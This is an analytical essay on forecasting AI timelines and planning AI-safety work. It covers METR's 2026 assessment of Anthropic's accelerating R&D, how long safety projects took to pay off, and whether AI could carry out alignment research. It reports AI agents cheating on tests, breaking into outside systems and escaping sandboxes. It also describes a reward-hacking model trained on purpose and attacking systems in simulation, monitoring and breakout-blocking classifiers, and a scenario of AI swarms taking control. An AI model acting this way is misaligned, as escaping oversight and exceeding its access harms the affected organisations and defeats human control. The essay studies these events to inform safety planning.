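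Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what they saw. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, counts of code changes, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself. The researchers interviewed about 15 key staff.

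The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's overall judgement was that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks was probably about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

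This result depends heavily on three unreleased models that no outsider can test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October. thezvi notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one large step, at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

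METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about that figure and thought other causes had probably played a large role at the start, in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the estimate implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI help.

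Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual workers does not speed up a whole company equally. The two figures can be compatible. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast, the whole would go about twice as fast, because the unchanged 45 percent would take up most of the remaining time.

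The researchers found no shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that was likely to stop progress within 12 months. They were not confident about this, because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more evidence came in.

Readers can check little of METR's report. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the full version, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could only disclose that material had been removed and say which findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors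 how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one coauthor received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work.

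### From a doubled pace to a date

A doubled pace of progress isn't enough to predict when transformative AI will arrive. The alarming forecasts also depend on the pace continuing to rise. Rodriguez describes how two years' worth of progress in one year could become two years' worth in six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those last three periods would fit six years' worth of progress into ten and a half months. The table shows how the same six years' worth would unfold from October 2026 under weaker assumptions.

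| Pace after October 2026 | Time for the first two years' worth | Time for six years' worth | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old rate | 12 months | 36 months | October 2029 |
| Rises by 30% with each two years' worth | 9 months | 22 months | August 2028 |
| Doubles with each two years' worth | 6 months | 10.5 months | September 2027 |

The first row only continues the trend METR measured. The last row requires each batch of progress to double the speed again, although ideas presumably get harder to find and experiments still take time to run. METR said only that it saw a significant risk of faster acceleration, because it had found no strong diminishing returns. It is also unclear whether six more years' worth of progress at the old rate would be enough for transformative AI, or more than enough.

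Several forecasters nevertheless moved their forecasts much earlier. Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." Greenblatt said that he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude models lead, which rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August. On that trend, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

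Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, described an even earlier danger on Patel's podcast. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself across the internet and overthrows the American government. Christiano thought this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stressed that the timing was highly uncertain. Mother Jones found that most people in AI safety still thought such extreme outcomes were more likely a few years away than a few months.

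### Objections to the doubled pace

Ord accepts the test scores but attributes part of the improvement to Mythos's training run, which was much larger than those of its predecessors. Larger runs usually bring a one-off gain, and after allowing for that, he estimates that the pace of progress is about 1.4 times the old one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well.

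METR's and Ord's readings lead to different forecasts. METR's fitted trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Ord's reading attributes about 21 points of last year's gain to steady progress and the other 8 to the larger training run, which implies a gain of about 21 points over the next year unless Anthropic makes another leap in scale. Between October 2026 and the end of 2031, the pace from before October 2025 would deliver about 5 years' worth of progress. Ord's pace would deliver the equivalent of about 7 years at that earlier pace, and METR's about 10.

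Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR said the redacted evidence strengthened its belief in the doubling. This answers Ord only for people who trust METR's judgement, since outsiders cannot examine that evidence. McCandlish's broad agreement adds some support, but he works for Anthropic, which chose what to redact.

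Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier ones, and a company that starts behind can copy what has worked elsewhere. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

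Faster growth in spending and other inputs may also explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments too. A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI grew 3 to 4 times a year throughout and Anthropic 10 times, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

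The strongest evidence against a general doubling comes from OpenAI, which published research later in November with richer data than METR could publish. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Its staff still found AI very valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or perhaps some of its gain came from catching up after all.

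Naam also argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 80 percent reliability, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was 4 hours, and a projection from newer capability scores is higher. But Naam estimates that on real tasks inside AI companies, the 80 percent horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The projection is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

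Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about 3. The rest may come from how tasks are selected, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, and real work is messier.

Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would close in 20 months if horizons doubled every four months, or in five years if they doubled every year. The more important part of Naam's case is therefore his claim that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. That claim covers only four months at one company, but it concerns the tasks that AI would have to take over to speed up its own development.

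A reanalysis of METR's data supports a similar distinction between the level and the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether real work follows the benchmark trend. METR has also become more cautious about its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

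Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one, and the company plans to have much stronger security and monitoring by the time it gets there. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic then stated in a filing for its share listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The filing is stronger evidence than the staff polls, but it is about the pace of progress and doesn't say when transformative AI will arrive.

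### What a planner can take from the forecasts

The example of the safeguard tests and the training programme shows how much these differences matter. The programme had three times the benefit of the tests but took six years instead of one. Assuming equal leverage in all worlds, it was the better choice if the chance that transformative AI had not arrived by year six was more than a third of the chance that it had not arrived by year one. Kokotajlo's distribution from before the METR report gives about a 90 percent chance of no arrival by year one and at least a 37 percent chance of no arrival by year six, a ratio of at least 0.41. So even Kokotajlo, a prominent believer in short timelines, would have had reason to choose the programme.

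That result depends on assuming equal leverage. On the same figures, the safeguard tests are the better choice if work counts more than about 1.4 times as much when AI arrives between years one and six as when it arrives later. On Ord's forecast, which is close to the later-arrival case in the original example, the multiplier would have to be about 7.5. We can't tell from a distribution of arrival dates whether the true multiplier is 1, 3 or 10.

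On Shlegeris's new view, the chance that transformative AI does not arrive in the first year is two thirds. Again assuming equal leverage, the training programme is then the better choice only if the chance of arrival within six years is below 78 percent. A planner would therefore need a six-year figure, which he has not given. It can't be inferred from the one-year figure, because someone could give the next year a one in three chance because the present seems unusually dangerous, and still expect a long wait if that period passes.

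The number of people who now expect early arrival is weaker evidence than it looks. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and others revised their views after the same report, and only METR and Anthropic have seen most of its evidence. Häggström had already begun to shorten his timelines and shortened them further after hearing Christiano. Levin largely defers to Greenblatt. If Ord is right about the jump at Mythos, many of these people have overreacted in the same direction, so averaging their dates will not remove the error. OpenAI's figures come from a different company's records, so they are a more useful check on METR's result than another forecast from someone who has read it.

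## How long safety work has taken to pay off

Planners can use forecasts to estimate how much time is left, but they also need to estimate how long a project will take. Past projects give some guidance. The times below run from the first public step, such as a paper or a bill, to when someone first uses the result in a real AI system or has to comply with it. The full times are longer because people usually work for months or years before making anything public.

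### Two lines of research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements instead of a score written by a programmer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) described an influential version. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward for training the system. Systems learned Atari games and simulated robot movements this way, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of their interactions. Some new behaviours took about an hour of human time to teach.

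Over the next three years, OpenAI researchers tried the method on language models, first to change their writing style and then to improve their summaries. In January 2022, four years and seven months after the 2017 paper, OpenAI made models trained with RLHF the default for developers using its models. In November 2022, five years and five months after the paper, it released ChatGPT, which used the same method.

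Part of that time was spent waiting for better models. OpenAI did not release GPT-3, the language model behind the 2022 versions, until 2020. If AI progress speeds up, such waits get shorter, so payoff times depend partly on arrival dates. Someone who expects fast progress but assumes that RLHF would take five years again will overestimate how long research that depends on stronger models takes to pay off. Doctorates and parliamentary votes would not speed up in the same way.

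People also disagree about how much RLHF helped. RLHF made assistants better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, but it also made them good enough to sell, which drew more money into building stronger systems. This disagreement doesn't change how long the method took to matter.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. One line of this work began in March 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers could understand an image-recognition model by tracing small groups of connected neurons. Olah then moved to Anthropic, where in October 2023 his team split the activity of a very small language model into thousands of patterns that people could name. By May 2024 the team had done the same with a commercial model. Anthropic first included such techniques in the safety assessment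 of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, five and a half years after the 2020 proposal. The researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to the model recognizing that it was being tested, to see whether it would behave worse.

Use in an assessment is a modest standard for saying a technique has paid off, because the assessment may still miss the danger. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its researchers are now using interpretability to study what the models understood at the time. If interpretability pays off only when it prevents a serious failure, it may not have done so yet, after more than six years.

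### A field and a book

For fields and books, the dates come mostly from the recollections of people who took part. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in it, and Ord says many governments want their help, so the field took about ten years to go from a proposal to being established. Its first useful advice to a government probably came earlier, but Ord does not date it. He also does not say how many of those people would have taken up the subject after ChatGPT even without Dafoe.

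There is less evidence of how long *The Precipice* took to pay off. The book came out in March 2020, but Ord does not say when he began it or when a reader first changed careers because of it. His figure of about five years is an estimate for books in general. He also describes Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years. This example shows how long growth can continue. However, all three examples are accounts by founders or authors of their own circles.

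### Two laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages over several years. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

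Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were also due to apply in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

The 2021 proposal did not include the part of the act most relevant to frontier AI, the specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations. Without a bill already under discussion, they would have had to start from the beginning after ChatGPT appeared.

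California moved faster, though its first attempt failed. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, 12 months after Wiener introduced it and 23 months after he introduced SB 1047. The longer figure is the better measure, because the argument over the first bill showed Wiener what the governor would accept.

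Even a law passed in time may require too little by then. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, but that Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. He now wants mandatory tests by outside experts and a government agency that can block dangerous models.

### Pauses and outside evaluators in 2026

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Later it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to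 release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. By 18 August it had begun to isolate risky work more strictly and had expanded its monitoring. The new monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and they use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor.

Despite these measures, there was another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reached the live internet. Engineers fixed the weaknesses, and training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

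At Anthropic, the comparable work took about a month. After disclosing its own incidents on 30 July, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, riskier reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff used the time to build a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test. By 31 August, the company had resumed the tests and most of the training.

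Bringing in outside evaluators was also quick. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days later, that a METR team had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk.

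OpenAI took 65 days to act on Altman's promise to assessors, and it offered less access than he had pledged. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the pledge.

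Once evaluators have access, their work still takes weeks or months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo plans to spend four months inside the company. If Apollo began in mid-November, it would finish in mid-March 2027, about six months after Altman's promise. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, the work behind METR's November report on Anthropic began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so the report is not an early result of the pledge.

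### The cases together

| Work | First public step | First real effect | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022: default models for OpenAI's developers | 4 years 7 months |
| Interpretability | March 2020 | September 2025: part of a safety assessment at Anthropic | 5 years 6 months |
| AI governance as a field (Ord's testimony) | about 2016 | No date given; hundreds of practitioners by 2026 | up to 10 years |
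| *The Precipice* (Ord's testimony) | not stated | No date given; published March 2020 | about 5 years, his estimate for any book |
| EU AI Act: first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act: enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: most high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027, as now planned | 6 years 7 months |
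| California's SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| OpenAI's September pause | September 2026 | Repairs by 1 October 2026 | 11 days |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | 12 September 2026 | 15 October 2026: access announced | 33 days |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | 12 September 2026 | 16 November 2026: agreements announced | 65 days |

Most of the slow cases took between four and seven years. If the annual chance of transformative AI is a constant 6 percent, a project that starts now and takes as long as the interpretability work did has a 71 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. At 14 percent a year, which roughly fits Greenblatt's June forecast, the chance is 44 percent. For a state law that takes as long as California's did, the chance is 89 percent at the lower rate and 75 percent at the higher one.

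The rows list very different effects, so the table cannot show that fast work is more worthwhile. During an 11-day pause, one company may fix a few dozen weaknesses, whereas a law can bind every large developer for decades.

### Why the list may mislead

Failures are harder to find than successes, and the slowest successes have not happened yet. Suppose ten research projects began in 2018. Three paid off after five years, three will pay off after twelve, and four never will. Someone who looks for successes in 2026 finds only the first three and concludes that such projects take five years, even though a new project of the same kind has only a 30 percent chance of paying off within that time. A planner who uses five years as the payoff time should therefore multiply the benefit by 0.3 as well as by the survival probability.

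Some failures did leave a public record. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, then dissolved it in May 2024. Anyone who expected results in 2027 was wrong because the organisation changed its plans, a risk unrelated to when AI arrives. SB 1047 would also have looked like a plain failure at the end of 2024, before SB 53 revived part of it.

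Payoff times also depend on the choice of starting date. Researchers had trained simple agents with human feedback since at least 2008, and counting from then would triple RLHF's payoff time. Counting from the first experiments on language models in 2019 would cut it to less than three years.

Legislatures can also move faster than the EU's main timetable suggests. The European Commission proposed the delay to the high-risk rules in November 2025, and it became law eight months later because the original deadline was close and the change was narrow. A serious AI accident could put lawmakers under similar pressure. Officials can act even faster under existing laws. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face incident. Five years is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a new, complicated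 law in ordinary conditions, but not for a government's response to a disaster.

### What the fast measures drew on

Anthropic could bring in six METR evaluators within 33 days because METR already existed and knew the company. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A project at another nonprofit evaluated that model, and the project became METR at the end of 2023. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, using unpublished documents and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. Employee-like access came about three years and seven months after the GPT-4 tests.

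The arguments for such access were also old. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared six days after the September pledge, with more than 100 signatories and detailed demands about independence and publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites work from January 2024 and January 2025 that explained why waiting to test a model until it is finished is too late. The July incident made companies more willing to listen, and people who had spent years on the question could tell them what to do.

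OpenAI's pauses relied less on earlier work. The company judged its Astra model against a "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, three months after Anthropic released the first policy of this kind. OpenAI also monitored its coding agents and main training runs, and after July it extended monitoring to many more activities. The first stage of the new system uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity, an approach researchers have tried on neural networks since 2016.

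Some experimental evidence also suggests that Anthropic's earlier work helped. The company had been building tools to detect cheating during training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty. To see what these safeguards had prevented, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that the spring work reduced the danger, but it relies on the company's own simulations, and Anthropic's normally trained models had still entered real systems.

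The responses were weakest where there had been less preparation. Anthropic's security work in the spring had largely not covered tests run by outside partners, and the incidents Anthropic reported in July happened in one partner's test environment. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt, said afterwards that they lacked good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. More time would have helped, but nobody could have invented a reliable method during the visit.

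Some of the benefit that people credit to short-term work in 2026 comes from people who trained evaluators, wrote policies or developed methods years before. Short-term work is still just as valuable to someone choosing a project today. Suppose an emergency evaluation is worth 10 units if trained evaluators exist and 2 if they do not. A person who can join METR this month should count the full 10, because the evaluators are already trained. A funder deciding whether to train people for a possible emergency in 2030 should count the difference of 8, multiplied by the chance that the emergency comes after the training is complete. If everyone does only short-term work, the evaluators of 2030 will have no more methods or trained colleagues than those of 2026.

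Money alone cannot fill that gap quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could use the money because it already had staff, methods and relationships with the companies. A new group with the same sum would have had to build these first.

### Fast measures without earlier safety work

A few measures owed little to the AI safety field. One may be Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Large firms can supply staff without waiting for safety nonprofits to train them. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and the evaluators' open letter opposes evaluators having other significant commercial business with the companies they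 assess. It is also too early in Accenture's work to tell whether general experience is enough.

Anthropic's security campaign is a better example. In April 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. They cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. These are ordinary security practices that engineers could apply without years of alignment research. The campaign still relied on skills that the software industry had already developed for other reasons.

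The clearest case is OpenAI's immediate halt in July. To stop the riskiest runs, managers needed a reason and the authority to give the order, not interpretability, trained evaluators or a better theory of AI behaviour. Restarting was harder because staff had to examine each type of work separately before it could safely resume. On 18 August, many of the runs involving Astra were still on hold until security was stronger.

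## Whether AI systems could finish slow research

A twelve-year research project that starts in 2026 will be less than halfway through if transformative AI arrives in 2031. AI systems that can do research might finish it, although a simple planning model would treat the work as lost. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI begins to improve itself. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that does such research as well as people do and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

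### Nesov's argument and Segerie's reply

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that a research agenda can be useful long before anyone completes it. Once AIs can do research, people will want to tell them what to study, and they can do this better if they already understand each line of research. Even a very incomplete theory gives them something specific to ask for. Without it, they would have to leave more of the choice to the AI. Nesov therefore thought that even someone who is sure AI will arrive soon could reasonably work on problems that humans alone would need decades to solve. His main example was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. The argument matters less for interpretability, which is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

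Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, replied to Nesov that short timelines probably still make such research about ten times less useful. He agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but writing it takes time away from monitoring current models or working on policy. He also doubted that agent foundations was heading in the right direction. If it isn't, handing it to AI systems could entrench its mistakes, and it might be better to give them less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps on how to check results. He suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing, which is a reason to examine it carefully but has no bearing on whether it is true.

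Segerie did not explain how he got a factor of ten. One reading is that an agenda keeps a tenth of its value if AI arrives before people finish it. The table applies this reading to an agenda that needs twelve years, assuming a constant annual chance that AI arrives and equal leverage in every year.

| Share of value kept if AI arrives first | Expected value at 6% a year | Expected value at 14% a year |
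|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 16% |
| One tenth | 53% | 25% |
| One half | 74% | 58% |

At 14 percent a year, the finished agenda would have to be worth 5.3 times as much as a one-year project if late work has no value. That multiple falls to 3.5 if the unfinished agenda keeps a tenth of its value, and to 1.5 if it keeps half. So a possible handover matters even on Segerie's estimate, though it doesn't come close to cancelling the effect of short timelines.

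### What a handover requires

An unfinished agenda keeps its value only if AI systems can carry it out, people can trust the results, enough time remains before the danger, and the agenda is clear enough to hand over. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 56 percent chance of being met, there would be about a 10 percent chance of meeting all four, which matches Segerie's factor.

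The agenda must also include something the AI would not have worked out by itself. AI systems that choose research directions better than people do would not need the agenda, and much weaker systems could not finish the research. Nesov's argument works best for systems in between, which can carry out research but are bad at choosing what to study.

The time condition is hard to meet for serial research. Suppose people complete three years of a twelve-year agenda, and AI researchers then have six months before the danger arrives. To finish the remaining nine years of work, they would have to work 18 times as fast as people, compared with 24 times if nobody had started. At double the human pace, which is roughly METR's estimate of the acceleration in well-specified work at Anthropic, they would need four and a half years. Because the head start saves only a quarter of the work, most of its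 value has to come from giving the AI researchers better direction, as Nesov proposed.

Dangerous AI may also arrive soon after the first AI systems that can do useful research. One reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out in a comment that companies can check capabilities research against objective measures such as revenue. Alignment research depends more on fallible human judgement, so it may be inherently harder to automate. If so, AI could speed up capabilities research before it can do much alignment research.

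Someone also has to decide to run the agenda. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader expected company leaders to decide because they control the computing power, and advised theorists to make their agendas credible to those leaders. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models. Access is already less open than the second reader hoped, because Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI R&D. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore had to run the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* on other models.

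### Tests with a clear score

AI agents have done best on safety problems with a numerical measure of success. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task, and then the results* reports that two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability in seven days. In five more days, the agents closed 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. But the best method closed only 47 percent of the gap on coding tasks, and it made no statistically significant difference to the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.

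In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks and proposed another. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

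Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the ten problems for which people submitted ideas. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20 percent. But the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people could not test their ideas before submitting them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would look about 13 points better than it really was. That is too little to explain the 65-point difference, but the chance to learn from earlier attempts might explain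 much of it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and the paper's current title drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

One part of the study comes close to testing Nesov's claim. The agents started from one human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so a direction prepared in advance added nothing on these tasks. But all the agents had a survey of published research to draw on, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy built on an approach that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one sycophancy run, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. This was only a single run, but it suggests that earlier human research helps the agents. Their heavy reliance on one approach also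 somewhat supports Segerie's worry about entrenching mistakes.

A handover would require AI systems to help align their more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a test covering the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This is more encouraging than the null result on Claude Sonnet 4, but it covers only problems that people already know how to measure.

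### Tests on open questions

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions whose answers can't be graded with a simple score. They took one from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The reviewers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

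The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

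Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons not to generalise far, but a less sceptical team would probably have rejected the papers too, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

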